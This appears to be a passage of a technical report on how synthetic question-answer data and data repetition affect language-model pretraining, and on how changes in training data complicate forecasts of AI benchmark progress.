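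Their experiments also suggest why the best mixture might change with model size. They trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from small to large lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much. The largest model's extra capacity therefore went disproportionately into knowledge, which fits the K2 Team's expectation that web text becomes more valuable in larger models.

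### Questions alone and questions mixed with web text

Direct measurements of how QA data scales come from smaller experiments. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a group led from Meta had a seven-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages as conversational questions and answers. The researchers trained models on ordinary web text, on the rewritten pages alone, and on mixtures of the two. They also tested pages rewritten in clearer prose and newly written textbook chapters. For models with one billion parameters, they fitted the loss to

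L(D) = B / D^β + E

This is the earlier scaling law for a single model size, so E now includes the loss from the model's limited size. Each mixture has its own values of B, β and E.

Training only on QA pages did not clearly beat training only on web text, but mixing the two did better than QA alone. Mixtures with one-third QA and two-thirds QA gave similar results. At the larger data budgets, mixtures with about a third rewritten text could reach the same loss as web text five to ten times faster.

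The best QA share fell as models and datasets grew, from about 50% towards 30%. The 30% figure is approximate because the detailed search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The decline agrees with the K2 Team's prediction, and both suggest that a larger run should use a smaller share of QA data. The benefit from the right share could still be larger in a larger run.

DaVinci-LLM did best with 70% QA data in its final stage, far above these shares, but its goals were different. The Meta-led group judged its models by their loss on general English text and deliberately left out code and mathematics. Its QA pages restated web content, while daVinci-LLM's data was largely worked mathematics. A mixture with too much QA data for predicting general text could still be the best for solving competition problems.

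### How far to trust the curve to eight trillion tokens

The Meta-led group fitted its formula to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and checked it against runs of 200 billion, where its predictions were off by 0.41% on average. The group then extended the curves to eight trillion tokens, 40 times the length of the longest run it had checked.

A curve that fits well at 200 billion tokens may still predict poorly at eight trillion, because different values of β and E can give almost the same curve over the range of the experiments. The table shows two made-up curves, A = 2 / D^0.30 + 2.5 and B = 2.105 / D^0.27 + 2.395, with D in billions of tokens.

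| Training tokens | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.500 | 4.500 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 3.502 | 3.525 | 0.023 |
| 100 billion | 3.002 | 3.002 | 0 |
| 200 billion | 2.908 | 2.898 | 0.010 |
| 8 trillion | 2.635 | 2.581 | 0.054 |

At 200 billion tokens the curves differ by 0.3%, less than the average error in the check. At eight trillion the difference is more than five times as large, which could easily reverse the order of two similar mixtures. The extrapolation is more trustworthy for large differences, such as the poor results of textbook chapters on their own.

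The check also didn't cover pure QA data. The group had only 100 billion QA tokens, enough for a 200-billion-token run with one-third QA but not for one with QA alone. At eight trillion tokens, even the one-third mixture would need about 2.7 trillion QA tokens. The formula treats all of these as new, so a developer would have to write 27 times as much QA data as the group had, or repeat data and get worse results.

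Other studies disagree about whether larger models stop benefiting from synthetic data sooner. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that improvements from synthetic mathematics data level off near 300 billion tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model reaches its best error rate on MATH at about one trillion tokens, while a three-billion-parameter model does so at four trillion. By this estimate, a trillion QA tokens would have taken daVinci-LLM past its fastest gains, but more tokens would still have helped.

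*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also found that larger models learn more from each synthetic token. To reach the study's target on a fixed set of articles, a 14-billion-parameter model needed 102 synthetic tokens for every token in the articles, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813. But in the much smaller fine-tuning experiments of *Optimsyn* (2026), the smaller model stopped improving first. An 8-billion-parameter model gained little beyond 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best overall with 40,000, the largest set.

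Larger models may therefore learn faster from good questions, and some can use more of them. The benefit can also be larger in absolute terms. In Kim and colleagues' study, synthetic data lowered the larger student's loss by at least 0.06 more than the smaller student's. None of these studies tested whether QA data would restart progress in a large model whose scores had already flattened.

### How often daVinci-LLM saw its questions

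The average number of times a model goes through a collection of text is

passes = share of the mixture × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the collection

For daVinci-LLM's QA data, this gives the figure of about four mentioned earlier. The model trained on 1 trillion QA tokens (300 billion in Stage 2-1 and 700 billion in Stage 2-2), drawn from a collection of 242 billion that excludes the unused web questions. This is a calculation, not a figure from Qin and colleagues, and it assumes the team sampled each set in proportion to its size. If the team favoured some sets, the model trained on those more often and on the others less.

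The same calculation helps test the team's explanation for the drop in code scores at high QA shares in Stage 2-1. The team suspected that the model overfit the small set of coding questions, learning those examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. The table assumes that these comparison runs lasted 500 billion tokens, like several others in the study.

| Run | QA tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|
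| Comparison run with 30% QA | 150 billion | 0.6 |
| Comparison run with 70% QA | 350 billion | 1.4 |
| Comparison run with 100% QA | 500 billion | 2.1 |
| Main run, Stage 2-1 | 300 billion | 1.2 |
| Main run, both stages | 1,000 billion | 4.1 |

Simple repetition is a weak explanation for the drop in code scores, and the loss of ordinary code is a better one. Sampling was proportional, so the model went through the coding questions as many times as the rest, which was only once or twice in the runs where code scores fell. Even if those runs had lasted a full trillion tokens, the model would have gone through the questions about four times at most. In the final stage, code scores rose with 70% QA data, although the model had already been through the questions once.

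However, counting passes can understate repetition. A model generated the largest coding set by combining and altering a small number of starting problems, and the largest mathematics set includes several solutions to the same question. Training on either set could therefore repeat nearly the same problem many times in a single pass. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that texts with the same meaning but different wording can also cause overfitting.

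Including the web questions the team left out would have lowered the average to 1.4 passes. It would also have shifted the subject matter from mostly mathematics and science to mostly general knowledge, so the MATH score could have fallen despite the reduced repetition.

### Repeating a small collection

Developers often treat four passes through a dataset as a limit. The figure comes from a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026), that study found that up to about four passes are as effective as new data. Returns diminish after that. Muennighoff's team repeated the whole dataset, whereas developers usually repeat a small, valuable part of a pretraining mixture and keep adding new web text.

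Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied the second situation in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). In more than 2,000 runs, they trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters on a mix of plentiful general text and a scarce collection, such as German text or mathematical web pages. The best number of passes through the scarce collection was as high as 15 to 20. The new general text seems to keep the model from memorising the scarce text.

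Their formula gives repeated text a decreasing value:

effective passes = 1 + r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

Here r is the actual number of passes, and r₁ sets how quickly the value of repetition fades. If r₁ were 5, for example, four passes would be worth 3.3 passes through new text, 20 would be worth 5.9, and no number of passes would be worth more than 6.

In other experiments, reported in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), loss began to rise when a collection was repeated too often, whereas formulas of this kind predict that it will level off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for overfitting that grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model capacity to unique data. The penalty would be largest for a large model trained on a small set of questions.

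In the Apple experiments, larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss before overfitting. They also needed less exposure to the scarce text. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by Christina Baek and colleagues at DatologyAI, tests whether it is better to mix a small specialised collection into pretraining or save it for fine-tuning. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. For some models, they mixed in a collection of about 300 million tokens on music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs from the start. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection, stopping when the model's loss on unseen text was lowest.

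Early exposure gave better results in all three subjects. For proofs, it raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH by up to six percentage points. A model pretrained on 33 repetitions of the music collection overfitted less in fine-tuning than one that had not been pretrained on it. The advantage grew with model size up to three billion parameters, the largest size tested.

The best share again depended on the length of training. For music, 10% worked best in runs under 30 billion tokens, but results with that mixture began to get worse at about 50 billion tokens, or 17 passes through the music data. By 200 billion tokens, 2% to 5% was best. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding the data in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than mixing it in from the start. DatologyAI's results therefore support early exposure only when the collection is large enough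 for the length of the run.

In the Apple and DatologyAI experiments, the scarce text usually made up a small part of the mixture, while QA data made up 70% of daVinci-LLM's final stage. These findings therefore don't imply that daVinci-LLM could repeat its questions 20 times. Its case is closer to repeating the whole dataset, for which four passes is the better guide. The main run stopped at about four passes, and its last gain of 3.12 points shows that going that far did no obvious harm.

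Repetition can also mislead developers who use short test runs to choose a data mixture. Zhou and colleagues mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in a run with one-sixteenth of the tokens differed by 85 percentage points from the best share in the full run. When they also shrank the Wikipedia collection to one-sixteenth of its size, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the difference fell to 10 points.

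The K2 Team's small runs had the same limitation. By the team's figures, its collections held roughly 750 billion tokens of fine-tuning-style data. A 20-trillion-token run with 13.1% of this data would go through the collections about 3.5 times, whereas the largest run used for the loss formulas would need only about 1% of them. The predictions therefore probably leave out the harm from repeating data, which would make the fine-tuning-heavy mixture look worse, though perhaps not by much at fewer than four passes.

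More varied data often helps more than extra passes over the same data. When Sedova and colleagues trained on only the best 1% of a web collection, the data repeated so often that the loss was 2.80 after 30 billion tokens. With the best 10%, the loss was 2.33. For QA data, the equivalent would be to accept somewhat weaker questions on new subjects, or to have a teacher model write more questions.

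### Where new questions could come from

Teacher models can already produce enormous amounts of text. The K2 Team made about ten trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data, about 40 times the size of the QA collection that daVinci-LLM used. The hard part is making varied questions with checkable answers.

A model asked repeatedly for programming problems tends to write similar ones. To vary them, the K2 Team gave the model a different starting point each time, combining one of 1,304 algorithms and data structures with a random piece of real code and settings for difficulty, style and subject. This produced 259 million tasks. Even tasks about the same algorithm shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences on average. This low overlap makes plain duplication unlikely, though tasks with different wording may still require similar reasoning.

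The mathematics collection was less varied. More than 80% of its problems came from programs that fill in templates, and those with the longest reasoning mostly involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its factors. A developer can generate unlimited problems of this kind and check every answer, but a model may learn little from more of them once it has seen a million.

Checking responses can itself reduce variety. The K2 Team also made writing tasks with rules a program could verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and kept only responses that followed every rule. Tasks with a single rule made up about half of the verified responses, but only 22% after the team removed duplicate prompts, because there were few different ways to write single-rule tasks.

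The K2 Team mostly left answers unchecked, which avoids this problem but passes on the teacher's mistakes. Some checks can help produce more correct answers to hard tasks. When the teacher failed a programming task, the team gave a second model the reference solution and hidden tests, and had it add hints to the teacher's reasoning without revealing the solution. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%, but this method works only where a reference solution already exists.

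*ARES* (2026) proposes a way to check answers outside mathematics, programming and short-answer questions. A model turns ordinary documents into questions, each with a reference answer and a weighted list of marking criteria. The stock of documents is large, so this could supply questions on almost any subject. But applying the criteria to a free-form answer takes judgement, and a marker that misapplies them will reward wrong answers.

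Even in programming, the hardest new problems may lack reliable answers. *QueST* (2025) trained a model to write difficult coding problems and had Qwen3-8B solve them. It treated the most common output for each test case as correct, and discarded test cases on which more than half of the solutions failed to run. During reinforcement learning, a student model earned lower rewards on these problems than on two other sets, which the researchers take as a sign that they are harder. But wrong answer labels would also lower the rewards, and such labels are most likely on problems that Qwen3-8B usually gets wrong.

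## How a change of training data affects forecasts of reasoning

Forecasters who extend a benchmark curve assume that whatever raised scores in the past will keep working the same way. A new kind of training data can make their forecasts too low or too high. In the daVinci-LLM run, a forecaster who extended the plateau would have predicted far too little improvement, and one who extended the later rise would have predicted too much. Both mistakes are also possible in forecasts of overall AI progress, but the outcome there depends on how often developers find new methods, which we can't learn from a single training run.

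### Three ways to change a score curve

Within a training run, scores usually rise quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple formula for this is

S(D) = S_max − A · D^(−a)

S is the score and D is the number of training tokens, in trillions. S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, A is how far the score is below the ceiling after the first trillion tokens, and a sets how quickly that gap closes.

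New data can change A, a or S_max. If A falls, the score jumps and then resumes its slow growth towards the same ceiling, which is a level shift. If a rises, the gap to the ceiling closes faster from then on, which is a rate change. If S_max rises, the model can eventually reach scores that the old data would never have produced.

The table shows a made-up run that follows S = 60 − 49 · D^(−0.5) and reaches a score of 40 at six trillion tokens. The developers then introduce new data, and within a trillion tokens the model moves onto a new curve. Each new curve has the same formula as the old one with one number changed.

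| Training tokens | No change | Level shift (A = 26.5) | Rate change (a = 0.817) | Higher ceiling (S_max = 68.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 trillion | 41.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 8 trillion | 42.7 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| 24 trillion | 50.0 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 58.5 |
| 100 trillion | 55.1 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 63.6 |

At eight trillion tokens, the new curves are within 0.6 points of one another. Seemingly similar daVinci-LLM runs differed by about a point, so nobody could tell these curves apart at that stage. By 24 trillion tokens the spread is almost four points, and by 100 trillion it is more than six.

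The level shift is equivalent to multiplying the number of tokens by 3.4. At seven trillion tokens, the model scores what it would have scored at 24 trillion on the old data. More training on the old data would eventually produce the same score, so the advantage shrinks from 8.5 points to about two as training continues. With the higher ceiling, the advantage stays at 8.5 points however long training lasts.

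The formula also shows why a plateau is hard to interpret. A score grows by roughly a · (S_max − S) / D per additional trillion tokens. At six trillion tokens, a score two points below its ceiling with a = 0.9 grows by 0.3 points per trillion, and so does a score 45 points below its ceiling with a = 0.04. The two curves look equally flat, but data that speeds up learning would barely help the first model and could help the second a great deal.

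### Forecasting the daVinci-LLM run

DaVinci-LLM's average score on 19 benchmarks was 39.58 at six trillion tokens, 48.60 at seven trillion and 51.72 at eight trillion. The table shows four simple forecasts of the score at eight trillion tokens.

| Assumption | Made at | Forecast for 8 trillion tokens | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plateau continues | 6 trillion | 39.6 | +12.1 |
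| The last gain of 9.02 repeats | 7 trillion | 57.6 | −5.9 |
| Growth stops | 7 trillion | 48.6 | +3.1 |
| Half the last gain repeats | 7 trillion | 53.1 | −1.4 |

A forecaster had good reason to expect the plateau to continue, because gains had slowed and the side branch with adjusted proportions of raw text barely improved. The forecast may have been right about raw text, but there is no published raw-text score at eight trillion tokens to check it against. The mistake was to treat a forecast about one kind of data as a forecast about the model. The size of the error doesn't depend much on the unusual jump in competition mathematics, since the average of the other 18 benchmarks, without MATH, still rose from 40.6 to 51.1.

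Extrapolating the gain of 9.02 points was harder to justify. Qin and colleagues tested the model about 12 times during that trillion tokens, and the later checkpoints already showed slower progress in code and science. They also report that scores on the nine general-knowledge tests changed very little in Stage 2. If those nine scores had stayed exactly flat, the other ten must have risen by about 17 points on average to lift the overall average by nine, and they would have had to rise by about another 17 to repeat the gain.

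The second gain was much smaller even though the share of question-answer (QA) data rose from 30% to 70%. Stage 2-1 brought 3.0 points for every 100 billion QA tokens, and Stage 2-2 brought about 0.4. The rest of the mixture changed too, so the decline doesn't measure the value of QA data alone. Still, it is a reason not to expect gains in proportion to the amount of data.

Halving the last gain gave the best of the four forecasts, but the only reason to prefer that rule is that we now know the result. Scores later in the run are just as hard to forecast. If each further trillion tokens added roughly a third of the previous gain, as the last trillion did, the score would be 53.3 at 11 trillion tokens. If each added another 3.12 points, it would be 61.1.

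One run isn't enough to decide between these possibilities. The team changed the mixture at six trillion tokens and again at seven, so the published averages give only one final score for each mixture, which is too few to fit the formula's three unknown numbers. The comparison run that stayed at 30% QA data was flat, which may indicate a level shift, but its scores started well below the main run's. It is also unclear how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the run, or whether a larger model would gain as much. The K2 Team predicted that the best of its three mixtures for a small model would be the worst for a large one.

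### Three curves that forecasters confuse

A plateau in a chart of scores means different things depending on whether the chart shows one training run, a series of models trained with equal computation, or the best score any model had achieved by each date.

| Curve | What stays the same | What a plateau suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The model and usually the kind of data | More of the same data no longer helps this model |
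| Successive models at equal computation | The amount of computation | Developers have stopped finding better data or methods |
| Best score by date | Only the test | Neither more computation nor better methods are helping, or the test is nearly solved |

DaVinci-LLM rose by 12 points on the first of these curves, but it raised the best average score for models of its size by only 0.3 points. Alibaba had released the previous best, Qwen2.5 3B, about 18 months earlier. On MATH, though, DaVinci-LLM scored 62.8, the highest of the eight models the team compared and more than 12 points above the next. A forecaster who tracked only MATH would therefore have recorded much more progress in small models than one who tracked the average.

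The best score can also rise steadily while every training run behind it levels off. This happens when each new model starts with better data, better methods or more computation, and levels off at a higher score than the last. Forecasters can therefore infer little about next year's best model from a plateau in one run, and they can't conclude from a steady rise in the best score that any particular model would benefit from more of the same data.

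In Patel and Han's example of progress at equal computation, better text produced a twelvefold saving between 2019 and 2025. That is a factor of about 1.5 a year, compared with 1.24 for better recipes, so changes of data account for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who excluded every change of data as a disruption would therefore have removed most of the progress at that small scale.

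### Limits at a given amount of computation

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), from Harvard and Stanford, studied progress at equal computation with much larger models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They asked what score developers can expect after post-training from a given amount of pretraining computation. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and tested more than 2,000 further models, with releases from 2022 to 2026.

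Post-training varies so much that the average model says little about what is achievable. For each benchmark, the researchers therefore estimated a limit that only about 2% of models exceed:

limit = y₀ + L · σ(b + c · z), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining computation. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that rises from y₀ towards y₀ + L. The researchers fitted the curve by penalising a model's score above it 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below, so about 98% of the scores lie beneath it.

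The table gives the estimated limits for 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about seven times as much as daVinci-LLM used in total.

| Benchmark | Skill | Limit at 10²⁴ operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice exam | 56.3% | Little |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Little |
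| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some early rise |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | Continued rise |

To see whether the limits were stable, Zhang and colleagues divided models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period scored above it. For BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A share two points below the target would mean that 4% of new models exceeded the limit, twice as many as intended. The last three periods were only three months each, so most of these tests covered just one quarter ahead.

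On MATH Level 5, more new models than expected exceeded the old limit. The pattern continued in tests of models released up to March 2026. The limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining computation, with little sign of a general rise for those with less.

The group also estimated limits for models with 13 billion parameters. From the start of the data to the end, the limit rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer training could explain much of both increases, because these estimates hold the number of parameters fixed but let the computation vary. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 20 times as much computation as one trained on one trillion. The 91-point gain in mathematics therefore isn't a measure of progress at equal computation, and the rise on MMLU-Pro doesn't necessarily contradict the stable limit found there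 at equal computation.

The researchers also found that base models score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. Post-training therefore has more room to raise mathematics scores, and developers can keep finding better ways to do so. This makes forecasts based on computation alone more reliable for tests of knowledge than for mathematics, where daVinci-LLM gained most.

Leaked questions don't seem to explain the advance. The group compared 90 models' scores on the AIME 2025 competition with their scores on MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores implied, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This check would miss the effect of practising competition problems in general, which would raise both scores. It also can't show whether the advance came from QA data in pretraining, reinforcement learning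 or some other improvement.

### Breaks in the trend of best scores

The best scores by date show a clear change of pace around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated both steps.

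On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions overall, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, brought an immediate jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

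A later analysis by Epoch AI measures the break in its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by six points a year without reasoning models and by 14 a year with them. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the trend with them started about 4.7 points above the trend without them, a jump equal to nearly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Extending both trends to January 2027 gives a gap of almost 23 points, about 18 of which come from the steeper slope.

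At first, though, the jump accounted for more of the change. A forecast that assumed a one-time rise of 4.7 points and a return to the old pace would have stayed inside Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record model until February 2025, about five months after the break. That range uses later data, so at the time it would have been even harder to tell a one-time jump from a change of pace.

The date of a break depends on the method too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI let the data determine the date and found that the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take a human programmer. If the true break came in April, reasoning models can't have caused all of it. To attribute a break to a particular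 change in training data, a forecaster needs to know when developers made the change, and the largest developers rarely disclose that.

The most capable models are the hardest to measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader's estimate was about half as long, so the range is consistent with anything from no progress to an elevenfold increase. METR's test had too few tasks that the model couldn't solve. According to Globaia, METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

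Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, and OpenAI's record of it has a sharp break in early 2026. As Kaplan notes, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of what later training will add.

### The case that trends continue

A forecaster can accept that every method eventually stops helping and still expect steady progress. Suppose each new method behaves roughly like daVinci-LLM's QA data, adding nine points to the best score in its first year, three in its second and nothing after that. If developers introduce one such method every year, the best score rises by a steady 12 points a year. If they introduce one every two years, it rises by an average of six. Once new methods stop arriving, growth falls to three points for a year and then stops. The trend depends on how often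 new methods arrive, which a forecaster can't infer from any single method's curve.

Recent history offers some support for this. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet within about eight months. According to IT之家, they had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. A forecaster who looked only at the flat loss would have missed most of the progress in that period. Pretraining then began to improve again, which a forecaster who had written it off would not have predicted.

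The supply of checkable data can grow as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, cites mathematics problems that models write and check themselves. Developers also build virtual environments where a model tries actions and receives rewards. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and by some guesses around 20% of computation goes into generating data.

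Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the publication Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" past shortages of data. He also thinks that AI systems will learn to learn from far fewer examples. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that this is possible. A model that mastered law, games and drug discovery might have acquired a general way of learning, and would then need only a little human data in each new field.

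Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI progress can accelerate even though every fundamentally new method arrives without training data about how to use it. Developers must spend time producing that data, which slows every step. If the delay is about as large for each new method as for the last, each step can still be faster than the one before. However, if later methods need data that takes longer to collect, such as the results of physical experiments or years of business decisions, the delays grow and could cancel the acceleration.

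### The case that each gain happens once

The opposing view is that current training methods may bring much less progress once developers have used up the easily checked tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers have targeted these areas, and reinforcement learning works well there.

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have instead made the data much broader and better. If so, each new ability requires new data, and progress in one field doesn't much reduce the amount needed for the next. DaVinci-LLM's small-scale results are consistent with this view, because questions about code helped little with science and questions from web pages helped little with code.

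Suitable data doesn't exist for many skills. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told Transformer that AI research itself draws on many skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing good experiments, coordinating projects and running huge computer clusters. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. Such delays could lengthen a rapid takeoff by several years. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed therefore argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence.

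Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading developers, told the publication Transformer about a more immediate shortage. Environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions require experts in attacking AI systems, and few such experts exist. McIntyre warns that developers who expand too quickly will "just produce slop". He has direct experience of the shortage, but because his company sells these environments, he also has an interest in stressing how hard they are to make.

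A temporary burst of progress can look like a lasting acceleration while it continues. Suppose the length of task that models can complete normally doubles every seven months, and a new method shortens this to three and a half months for two years before the old pace returns. Models would then complete tasks about 11 times as long as they otherwise would have, but this puts them only two years ahead of the old trend. On a logarithmic chart, the line after the burst is higher but has its original slope, so a forecaster who extended the faster slope would overestimate task length in every later year.

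The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Forethought agrees that data limits will slow progress, and Reed expects delays of years rather than a permanent halt. They differ mainly on whether skills learned from checkable tasks transfer to other work, and on how quickly developers can produce data for work where those skills don't transfer. The evidence from question-answer data doesn't settle either question. Training on court opinions with added reasoning slightly improved scores on science tests, but the clearest gains from training on worked problems were on similar problems.

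### What recent frontier scores add

Recent frontier results are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 on a test of visual puzzles that require a model to work out a rule from a few examples. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of the problems.

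A forecaster who expected either score to stay near its starting point would have been wrong by more than 90 points. These results are strong evidence against the view that methods for checkable reasoning were nearly exhausted in 2025. They are consistent with new methods continuing to arrive, but also with developers scaling up a single very productive method over 18 months.

Nobody outside the companies can attribute the gains to QA data, because the later models also had more reinforcement learning, more time to reason and, by OpenAI's own measure, much better pretraining, and OpenAI hasn't published the data mixtures. Scores on both tests are now so close to 100% that they can't show whether progress continues.

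Both tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so they don't address the sceptics' main doubt, which is about work that can't be reliably checked. The evidence on such work is less encouraging. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written software fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real programming projects. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that models completed reliably at OpenAI were much shorter than the extended curves implied, and their length grew much more slowly between June and October. Four months is a short period, and the tasks that employees give AI may differ from those in a benchmark. Still, a forecaster should not assume that a jump in test scores means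 an equal jump in useful work.

### Working rules for forecasters

Forecasters should first record every known change of data alongside the scores, including when it happened, what share of the mixture changed, who or what wrote the new text, and whether the learning rate changed too. They can then fit the periods before and after the change separately. They should also state the condition behind any forecast of a plateau. In the daVinci-LLM run, the forecast "scores will stay near 40" was clearly wrong, but "scores will stay near 40 if the team continues with raw text" may still have been right.

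Forecasters should choose some benchmarks that don't resemble the new training questions, preferably before they see the results. For daVinci-LLM, newly written competition problems would test whether the gain on MATH extends beyond familiar questions, and SuperGPQA would test whether it extends to other sciences. If scores jump only on the closely related test, the new trend in its scores is a poor guide to reasoning in general. Forecasters also need tests on which models still score well below the maximum, because a score of 96% leaves little room to measure further progress.

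When models have had different amounts of training for a task, it helps to compare them both before and after giving them the same fine-tuning on it. In an experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this fine-tuning almost erased the newer models' lead. Forecasters can use the scores from before fine-tuning to predict how the next released model will score, since its developers will probably train it for the task too. To judge whether models are learning more from each unit of computation, they should use the scores from after fine-tuning.

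Finally, the range around a forecast should be wider in both directions than the scatter of past scores suggests. For daVinci-LLM at seven trillion tokens, a range from no further gain (48.6) to a full repeat of the previous gain (57.6) would have contained the result. At six trillion, the run's own scores gave no sign of a coming jump, but earlier experiments did. Akter and colleagues had found that a broad set of QA data raised the average score after pretraining by 11.4 points. Adding that to the six-trillion score of 39.6 gives an upper end of 51.0, which is still slightly too low.

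A forecaster who extended Epoch AI's September 2024 line for models without reasoning would also have underestimated the frontier, predicting about 144 points for June 2026 when the actual record was 162.5. Epoch AI's current line implies about 170 for January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176, but that range assumes that the trend since 2024 continues. A new method could push the record above the range, and a shortage of checkable data could keep it below. In the summer of 2026, no model in the index beat the June record before September, while the trend line rose to 165. That pause was too short to show a slowdown, but a forecast that allows only for faster progress would not account for a longer pause.
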